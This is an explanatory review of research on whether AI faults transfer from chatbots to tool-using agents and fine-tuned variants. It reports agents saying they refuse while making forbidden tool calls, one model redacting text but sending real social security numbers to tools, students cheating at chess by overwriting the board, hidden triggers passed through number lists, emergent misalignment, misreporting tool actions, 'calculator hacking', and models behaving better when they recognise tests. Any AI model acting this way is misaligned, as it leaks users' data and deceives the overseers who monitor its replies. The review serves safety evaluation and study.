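Claude looks much safer than the other models mainly because it seldom used the tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. DeepSeek also improved when encouraged to use tools because, for unknown reasons, it used them less. A bank can't take much reassurance from these results, since a system gets no work done without calling its tools.

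The gap rate can also mislead, because a model that never refuses has no gaps. Looking only at runs where the text was safe is more informative. With the prompt that encouraged tools, GPT-5.2 gave a safe refusal in 266 runs but still attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The figure was 7% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. Under the safety prompt, it ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. A bank's system prompt may therefore matter as much as its choice of model, but none of these prompts made a refusal fully reliable.

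Some of the gaps may be less alarming than they sound. The benchmark scores the last reply, after all the tool calls, so a model that looked up the records and then declined to pass them on because of what they contained also counts as having a gap. Of the 219 gaps that remained under the safety prompt, 167 involved a single forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira think such cases are hard to attribute to exploration, but a model that began to comply and refused after seeing the records would also produce one lookup followed by a refusal. This explanation doesn't fit some of GPT-5.2's runs, in which it redacted sensitive details in its text but put the real ones, such as social security numbers, into its tool calls.

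The benchmark also has no chat-only condition, so it doesn't show what the same model would have said as a chatbot. It does show that an agent's words are a poor guide to its actions, which matters to anyone who monitors an integrated system by reading its replies.

### A transfer limit with and without tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) compared the behavior of two open models with and without tools. They gave the models the rules of a simulated bank, which forbade any single transfer over $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger transfer into smaller ones. They generated five kinds of requests, 50 of each. Each model got every request three times: without tools, with tools that let forbidden transfers through, and with tools that blocked them. The table shows how often the models attempted or made a forbidden transfer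 when they had tools.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous, such as an "internal adjustment" | 85% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never broke the rules in its text, but Mistral did in up to 18% of cases, depending on the kind of request. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports perfect compliance for both models. Part of the jump from 0% to 85% is true by definition, because a chatbot without tools can't make a transfer. The more important finding is that Llama often ignored the limit when it could act, even though it could apply it correctly in text.

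In one example, the user asked for a $2,000 transfer and described it as an internal correction. As a chatbot, the model refused because the amount was over the limit. With the permissive tools, it made two transfers of $1,000, which the rules also forbade. With the blocking tools, it tried to send the full $2,000. The two runs with tools should have started the same way, because their settings differed only in what happened after a call and the researchers had set the randomness of the output to zero. Something else may have varied between them.

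Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of the arithmetic cases but completed them in only 41%, and they conclude that blocking hides many violations. But they measured attempts with the blocking tools and completions with the permissive tools, which blocked nothing. They may simply have divided the completed violations by the number of runs in both settings combined. Each setting had 50 arithmetic requests, and 41 violations are 82% of 50 but 41% of 100. In that case, Llama may have broken the rule equally often in each setting.

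The distinction between attempted and completed violations is still useful, and Cartagena and Teixeira provide better evidence for it. In a third of their runs, software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. Under the neutral prompt, this reduced leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It did not detectably reduce attempts, though the experiment could have missed a drop of less than about 10 points. A later paper, *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), likewise found that models kept proposing unsafe actions after refusing in words, even when they couldn't execute them. A bank whose ledger enforces the limit will probably see few bad transfers, and it will learn little from its records of completed transfers about how often the model attempts bad ones.

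### When the tools start to matter

Moving a model from chat to tool use changes several things at once, including the prompt, the available actions and the instruction to act. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) criticise Yu and colleagues for not separating these changes. Rodríguez's team gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public benchmark, and added the changes one at a time. The first condition was ordinary chat. The second added a system prompt that encouraged tool use but provided no tools. The third made the tools visible but told the model to answer in prose, and the fourth told it to carry out the request.

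The agent-style prompt had little consistent effect. Visible tools lowered every model's refusal rate, even though the models had instructions to reply in prose. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in chat, 55% with tools visible, and 10% when told to act. Gemma 4 12B changed much less, refusing 94%, 87%, and 78% in the same three conditions. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-20b refused 99.8% of requests in chat and 79% when told to act.

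Seven of the eight models refused at least 89% of the requests in chat, so a chat test would have made those seven look about equally safe. When told to act with tools, the eight models refused between 10% and 79%, and their ranking by refusal rate only weakly matched their ranking in chat.

With tools, the models still seemed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Rodríguez and colleagues could tell the two apart by looking at the models' internal activity, but a request had to register as more harmful before a model with tools refused it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) describes a similar split in three models, which could judge that an action should be blocked when asked about it but still preferred that action when choosing what to do next.

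Some of the difference between the chat and tool results in this experiment could come from the scoring. An automated judge decided whether the chat answers were refusals, while the researchers detected compliance when the models had tools by looking for the relevant calls. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, though many current deployments would leave it on.

Reasoning may not be enough to solve the problem, though. Cartagena and Teixeira allowed the models some reasoning and still found gaps. In its reasoning for one IT scenario, Claude identified a jailbreak and resolved to follow good security practice. It then requested four production secrets, including a database password, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. A rough keyword search suggested that Claude had recognised a risk in 222 of the 254 unsafe runs the researchers classified.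 A forbidden request may go through if a company relies on the model to be careful and the model assumes the company's access controls will block the request.

### One model in several scaffolds

Studies that change only the scaffold are more reassuring, at least for some kinds of scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tests six models for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and appropriate refusal, both through direct API calls and in three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the first one's answer. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

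Across 60,112 scored answers, the models answered safely 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with a critic. Both differences from direct calls were within the two-point margin the study had set in advance for equivalence. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%.

Much of that fall occurred because most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split them up. Putting the options back recovered 40–91% of the loss for four models on two of the tests, but none of it for Llama 4. The fall therefore doesn't show that the models' values changed. But a hospital could run into the same problem if its software split up a patient's question and left the allergies out of the part about the prescription.

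The averages also obscure differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Anyone who tested only one of these models and generalized to the other would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

The tools in that study were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, none of which could do damage. In *V³AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models programming tasks in which they could leak passwords or delete protected data. They then checked what had actually happened, for instance by searching a receiving server's records for a planted password. They tested 11 models in up to five scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex.

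An idle or incompetent model looks safe, so each of the 212 risky tasks has a harmless twin that requires similar work. A system's safety score counts a risky task only if the system completed its twin. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the twins and caused harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted. The choice of scaffold affected safety more for strong models than for weak ones, which were vulnerable in every scaffold. A bank that puts a leading model in its own scaffold therefore has particular reason to test the combination.

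A scaffold's overall safety score can also be misleading. *HarnessSafe* (2026) compares seven scaffold configurations and gives Codex CLI the highest overall score, 62.3, and Kimi Code the lowest, 43.3. But Codex CLI had the lowest score on risks from skills (packaged instructions that an agent can load), at 47.0 compared with 70.0 for Claude Code.

Evidence on reliability is similarly mixed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 series of coding requests in a minimal scaffold, then moved them to three other scaffolds. None of the three raised any model's first-attempt success rate. Seven of the 12 comparisons were compatible with no difference, and the largest drop was 29 percentage points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well model rankings agree across scaffolds and found reliabilities from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, although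 the lower estimate is very uncertain.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) avoids testing inside commercial scaffolds because they change between releases, which makes earlier scores impossible to reproduce. A hospital that builds on such a scaffold also can't reproduce its own earlier test results after a new release.

### How much the artificial scenarios matter

Most of the refusal experiments used requests that few employees would ever make. Yu and colleagues describe theirs as stress tests and expect lower rates in routine use. The simulated tools in the GAP benchmark also return everything without checking who is asking, whereas a real hospital database should check permissions. The rates of forbidden calls are therefore better evidence of what models will try under pressure than of how often a hospital would have an incident.

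*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gave six models more ordinary work, office tasks in realistic copies of services such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack. Some tasks contained traps, such as confidential data that the model should not forward or protected emails it should not delete. With full instructions for using the services, the models acted unsafely in 7–33% of trials, depending on the model and scaffold. In one scaffold, five models had similar success rates of 53–63%, but their rates of unsafe action ranged from 7% to 23%, so competence was a poor guide to safety even on these tasks. Simulated coding traffic, covered in a later section, comes closer to everyday use.

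The age and size of the models weaken some of these studies more than others. Results from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The six models in the GAP benchmark were much closer to the frontier when Cartagena and Teixeira tested them in February 2026, and Opus 4.8 is newer still. Its 20.9% rate of harm shows that the problem isn't limited to small models, but the newest models could be better or worse.

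### Which chat findings carried over

Refusals in chat carried over only partly to tool use. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests, once in chat and again with tools. They report how often a model made an unsafe tool call after refusing the matching request in chat. The last column of the table gives the rate for requests the model did not refuse in chat, which they don't report but which can be calculated from their other figures.

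| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call if it refused in chat | Unsafe call if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

For every model, an unsafe tool call was less likely when the model refused in chat. The rate fell by roughly half for Llama but by only about a sixth for Qwen. A chat refusal is therefore real but weak evidence that a model will act safely with tools. Command R again shows how inactivity can look like safety, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every call was unsafe. The comparison is imperfect because only the requests with tools named the tools to use.

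A safety prompt helped all five models, but unevenly. It lowered the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Factual knowledge carried over much better. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, none of the scaffolds significantly lowered accuracy on a set of factual questions about AI. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models scored 83.5% when called directly, 84.4% with ReAct and 87.6% with a critic, but 64.2% with map-reduce. A model that gets a fact wrong in chat will probably get it wrong in a hospital's scaffold too, unless the scaffold looks up the answer.

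In tests for bias, the critic's effect depended on whether the passage contained the answer. When it didn't, and choosing a person would mean relying on a stereotype, the critic made models slightly more likely to say that the answer wasn't there, from 96.8% to 98.6%. When the passage did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A bank that added a critic to make its system fairer could end up with one that too often fails to use information in the customer's file, a fault that users of the plain chatbot would seldom have seen.

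## Experiments on models that share a base

A chatbot and a bank's system can differ in post-training as well as in prompts and tools. To find out how much post-training matters, researchers take one model, adapt it in several ways and check which faults remain. Much of the early work was about social stereotypes.

### Stereotypes after fine-tuning and after prompting

According to the bias transfer hypothesis, stereotypes that a model learns in pretraining cause harm in whatever task an organisation adapts it for. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* using RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it for two tasks, identifying people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed and recognising toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

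Before fine-tuning, the researchers reduced the base model's stereotypes with a debiasing method, added random noise to some of its weights, or replaced it with a random network that had no pretraining. The bias of the fine-tuned models mostly didn't change, which suggests that the base wasn't its main source. However strongly the researchers debiased the base, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography.

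The fine-tuning data explained much more than the base model's bias did. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of the model's recognition rate for women to its rate for men was 6.5% higher. Reducing the base model's bias by about as much as debiasing did for nurses changed that ratio by only 0.5%.

Clean fine-tuning data might not have solved the problem. In the toxicity task, the model flagged harmless comments as toxic when they mentioned certain groups. Steed and colleagues removed every mention of those groups from the fine-tuning data and compared the resulting pattern of bias with the original.

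| Base model | Fine-tuning data | Correlation with the original bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Groups removed | 0.93 |
| No pretraining | Unchanged | 0.64 |
| No pretraining | Groups removed | 0.09 |

Both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning comments seem to have contained the prejudice, so removing it from one left it in the other. If a bank traces its model's bias to its own fine-tuning data, the model could still have the bias after the bank cleans that data.

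In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) kept each model's weights fixed and changed only the prompt. They tested Falcon, Mistral and two sizes of Llama 3 on 3,160 sentences in which "he" or "she" refers to one of two people with different occupations. They first measured which occupation each model favoured when it continued the text, then asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

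The biases in the two formats had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. The correlation was still at least 0.92 when the model was prompted to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny.

But a high correlation only means that the same occupations lean the same way. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22% when it continued the text to 10% in the multiple-choice format, and the correlation was still 0.94. Asking for gender equality did much less, and lowered Llama 3 8B's bias only from 27.8% to 25.8%. (The averages for Mistral are less reliable, because its row for questions without examples repeats Llama 3 8B's figures exactly, which is probably a copying error.)

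The two studies are compatible. Steed and colleagues retrained a model on new data, while Mackraz and colleagues compared a set of weights with itself, which makes their finding of strong agreement less surprising. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so the prompting study by Mackraz and colleagues is closer to what most of its customers will do.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are so old. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) extended the second study but used the same four models. It compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which is closer to comparing two variants of one base. The biases were somewhat smaller in the tuned versions, but for Mistral and Falcon their correlation with the base models' biases was above 0.98. With prompting, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic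 status, but as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. Models in 2026 get far more reinforcement learning than these did, which could weaken the link further.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from training data that shows no trace of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe a typical experiment:

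1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names owls, but how often depends heavily on the training method. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student named cats only 3% of the time if training could change all its weights, but 87% of the time if it could change only a very small adapter (extra weights added to the frozen model).

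In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had attributed the effect to LoRA, the standard kind of adapter. Feng and colleagues traced part of that result to using the same learning rate for adapters of every size. They also got strong transfer when they trained all the weights on 500,000 lists, so the artefact explanation looks wrong.

Nief also found that students often lost the trait when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. In one set-up, a student named wolves 50% of the time under the original prompt, 20% under a ChatGPT prompt and 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training. A trait that a model acquired under a chatbot's prompt could therefore be much weaker under a bank's prompt. This weakening isn't guaranteed, since OpenAI's goblin habit spread well beyond the prompt it started with.

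Traits more serious than a love of owls can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher so that it cheated at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. If a chat model passed a hidden rule like this on to a bank's model, users of either might not notice until someone happened to trigger it.

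In both experiments, the students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next numbers. These probabilities contain more information than the numbers alone. The French rule also passed through ordinary number lists, but this took 50 times as much data and peaked at 17%. Dubiński and colleagues don't claim to know whether any of this happens in commercial training.

### Why the shared starting point matters

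Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain the effect. In simplified form, suppose that the teacher and student start with the same weights, and that training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. On any given input, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. The student has the same J, because it has the same starting weights. One training step that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's (by reducing the squared difference) changes its weights by

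Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is a small positive step size. The movement in the teacher's direction is then

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so this step never takes the student away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of random numbers. If the teacher's shift was a training step towards favouring owls, the student also moves in that direction or stays where it is. A student with different starting weights would have a different matrix, and the product could be negative.

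The proof covers only a small step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof does not guarantee that the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction throughout training, especially if the teacher has moved far from that point.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a small image classifier over many training steps. The network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher to read handwritten digits, then trained a student to match only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then read 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

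On average, 78% of the student's training steps also pushed it very slightly towards reading digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. So a tiny but persistent push was enough to teach the skill, at least in this toy network.

The theory fits commercial variants less well. Feng and colleagues started the teacher and the student from the same post-trained snapshot of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, whereas a provider's chat and coding variants have already diverged in post-training.

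### Teachers and students with different bases

Cloud and colleagues tried to pass an animal preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, but it did not transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports six more attempts, using three animals in each direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model. In four of the six, the student named the animal less often than before, and the largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%.

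Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with a skill. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in a text, then trained students on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. In the best set-up, a Qwen student improved from 27% to 60%. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, almost the same as the 9.3% of a control trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen. Direct training raised Nemotron to 81%, so it could learn the task.

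However, "same base" can mean several things. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated them using Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers released versions with different starting weights and different orderings of the pretraining text. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than in any control student. The last column gives those students' median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

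| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is well above chance, so a shared base isn't necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger when the student sees only the teacher's text. Preferences also passed between different late checkpoints of the same pretraining run, which suggests that two variants don't need identical weights.

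The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this effect was easier to explain than subliminal learning through numbers, because the teacher gave higher probabilities to animal words, and transfer fell sharply when the researchers left those words out.

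This matters for version churn because a provider can see all the probabilities of its own models and may use an old model to train a new one. Replacing the base would then not guarantee that the old model's habits disappear. But most of Tang's detailed results come from a model with only 160 million parameters, so the size of the effect in a commercial model could be very different.

### Narrow training that causes broad faults

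Two models can also share a base and behave very differently. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took a safety-trained model and fine-tuned it on computer code with security flaws. It then gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training on a narrow task led to much broader bad behaviour.

Other kinds of data have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on a separate honesty test from 56% to 46%. The original and fine-tuned versions share all of their pretraining and nearly all of their post-training. Users of the original could have reported no misaligned answers while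 a bank running the fine-tuned version got them often.

Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when the training data is not obviously bad. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some. An organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own respectable documents should therefore test it on unrelated questions afterwards.

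Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the base model determines which questions get harmful answers after fine-tuning. They scored the pretrained model's answers for harmlessness and compared the scores, question by question, with those of the fine-tuned models. The average correlation was about 0.3, so the base model's scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' scores. Fine-tuning the same model on different narrow datasets produced different patterns of failure.

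The starting model still had some influence. Zhang and colleagues used its internal activity on a question, measured before any narrow fine-tuning, to predict 20–50% of the variation in how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning. This measurement is useful to a researcher with access to the weights, but a bank that rents a model through an API can't make it.

It also seems hard to keep the damage narrow by adjusting the training. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules on the financial advice, hoping to teach the advice without the broader misbehaviour. None gave meaningfully better general behaviour for the same success on the training data. This may be because, as earlier work they cite found, training produces a general tendency to misbehave more easily than one confined to a single subject.

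### Mistakes that models have in common

Factual mistakes are much less specific to one variant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
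|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% |
| Added by having the same company | 2 points | 7 points |
| Added by having the same architecture | Not measured | 8 points |

Two Llama models, one of which Meta had built by adding vision to a language model, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Some pairs with no known connection agreed about as often. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced that the models were related.

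On Helm, how often two models gave the same wrong answer depended more on their accuracy than on whether the same company made them. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models of average accuracy from the same company, the figure is about 62%. A hospital that runs Claude should therefore probably check medical facts that ChatGPT gets wrong.

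These figures overstate the risk in one respect, because they only cover questions that both models got wrong. Suppose the hospital's model correctly answers half of the questions the chatbot got wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer as the chatbot on 60% of the rest, it would repeat 30% of the chatbot's mistakes. Random guessing is also a low baseline for agreement, since people who write multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options tempting. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake. This would affect the most accurate models most, so it may explain part of their high agreement.

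Shared mistakes also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it approves mistakes it would have made. The effect was especially large for models from the judge's own company. A hospital that has one variant check another from the same provider would miss some of the mistakes they share.

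### Which faults a shared base carries

Factual errors are the faults most likely to carry over from a chatbot to a bank's AI system built on the same base model. The direction of a stereotype also tends to carry over, but changing only the question format can halve its strength. Tan, Wen and colleagues found in *One Leak Away* (2025) that fine-tuned models also tend to inherit weaknesses in their safeguards from the model they started from.

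Post-training has much more influence over how a model behaves toward people and what it will and won't do. It can add flattery, verbal tics or a readiness to give harmful advice, and it can remove them within weeks. A bank can therefore infer little about these faults in its own system from a chatbot built on the same base, unless the two systems also share the relevant post-training.

Separate post-training doesn't completely prevent traits from spreading between variants, because a provider may train one variant on another's answers, and those answers can pass on a trait without mentioning it.

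Faults that post-training removed can also return. Zhang and colleagues note that fine-tuning can overwrite some of a model's earlier safety training, and that the resulting behaviour may sometimes resemble the pretrained model's. A bank that fine-tunes the model could then bring back a fault that the chatbot's users no longer see.

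## Forecasting a new model's faults from an older model's conversations

When a bank is about to move to a new snapshot, people have reported faults from everyday use only in older models. OpenAI has run the most direct test of how well an older model's record predicts a newer model's behavior, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used real ChatGPT conversations with one model to forecast how often the next model would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real traffic after the new model's release.

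### How deployment simulation works

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model.
2. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. GPT-5 Thinking, acting as a grader, checks the reply for each of 20 kinds of fault. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast.
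5. After the release, they run the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for a train fare and it invented one. The researchers would delete the invented fare and see whether GPT-5.4 also makes one up.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others cover ways of misleading the user, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four Thinking models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The team made its GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the real results, but revised them after the release because it had improved the simulation. It made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

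Real conversations also have an advantage over written tests, because models often recognise a test and may then behave better than usual. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional evaluations.

### How good the forecasts were

When a fault's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI already had another way to predict such changes, using difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. In those nine, the simulation got the direction of 12 of 13 large changes right (92%), while the difficult prompts got 7 right (54%).

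Three of the prompts' six misses were about extremist content. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts couldn't show a change in either direction. Without that category, the simulation was right in 9 of the 10 remaining cases and the prompts in 7. The simulation still looks better, but ten cases is a small sample.

The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of fault and model. The most common faults appeared in about 300 of every 100,000 replies and the rarest in about two, so a forecast can get a high correlation just by rating common faults above rare ones. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

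### Why a forecast of no change did about as well

Williams and colleagues expected the simulation to beat this no-change forecast for GPT-5.4, but it didn't. The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, in faults per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2's real rate (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
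| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts it has reasoned are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer than the other forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse on a measure that penalises a forecast more the less likely it made the real counts. If the two forecasts were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three (p = 0.66).

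The result depends heavily on a few common faults. Without the category for false facts, the simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast. For a while the researchers also had the wrong GPT-5.2 rate for that category, 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The p-value was then 0.20. The result doesn't establish that either forecast is better in general.

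The no-change forecast did well because many rates hardly changed. Nine of the 20 changed less than 1.5-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the median change was about 1.5-fold. That is fairly good evidence that faults carry over between closely related models in the same product, but it doesn't show why. The models were related, and ChatGPT kept many of the same users and tools. Any of these could have kept the rates stable.

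In one important exception, GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools did about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted this increase almost exactly, but someone who assumed no change would have missed it.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, emphasises the faults whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave a closer estimate than a forecast of no change in 8 of 11 such cases. These are the most important faults to predict, but the comparison favours the simulation because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every case. Nobody knows before a release which faults will be in this group.

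Before a release, people do know which faults the simulation predicts will change. In eight categories, its predicted rate for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in only five of them. The direction results above are better partly because they come from comparing simulated rates for both models, which cancels out some errors. OpenAI has since used this kind of comparison to predict changes.

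The rate of a typical fault varied more during one model's time in ChatGPT than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept updating the system prompt. But the largest changes tended to come with new models.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 was the first model to show a behaviour OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers know of in ChatGPT over the period they studied. Their automated audit found it when they retrospectively simulated GPT-5.1, so the method could have revealed it before the release.

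The simulation failed worst at forecasting this fault's rate in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction and more than triple GPT-5.2's rate.

The predicted rate could have been wrong because people asked GPT-5.4 for different things than in the older conversations, or because GPT-5.4 behaved differently in the simulation than in ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period in ChatGPT. Any remaining error had to come from the simulation, because the model and the kind of conversation were now the same.

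Most of the large errors, including this one, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. This implies GPT-5.4 calculator-hacked at least eight times as often in ChatGPT as in the simulation, even in the same kind of conversation.

The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since corrected that difference. Tools are a harder problem because a web search today may not return what it returned last month.

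OpenAI underestimated a tool-related fault by a factor of 21, even though it had the right weights, hundreds of thousands of real conversations and its own engineers. A hospital that tests a new snapshot in a copy of its system with simulated tools could make the same mistake, so this result is a reason for caution about the hospital's own tests as well as ChatGPT's record.

### The traffic that the main study left out

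The main results cover only ordinary ChatGPT use. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, along with temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They therefore used conversations with an earlier version of ChatGPT to forecast faults in a later one. They did not test whether ChatGPT conversations can predict faults in an integrated system such as a bank's.

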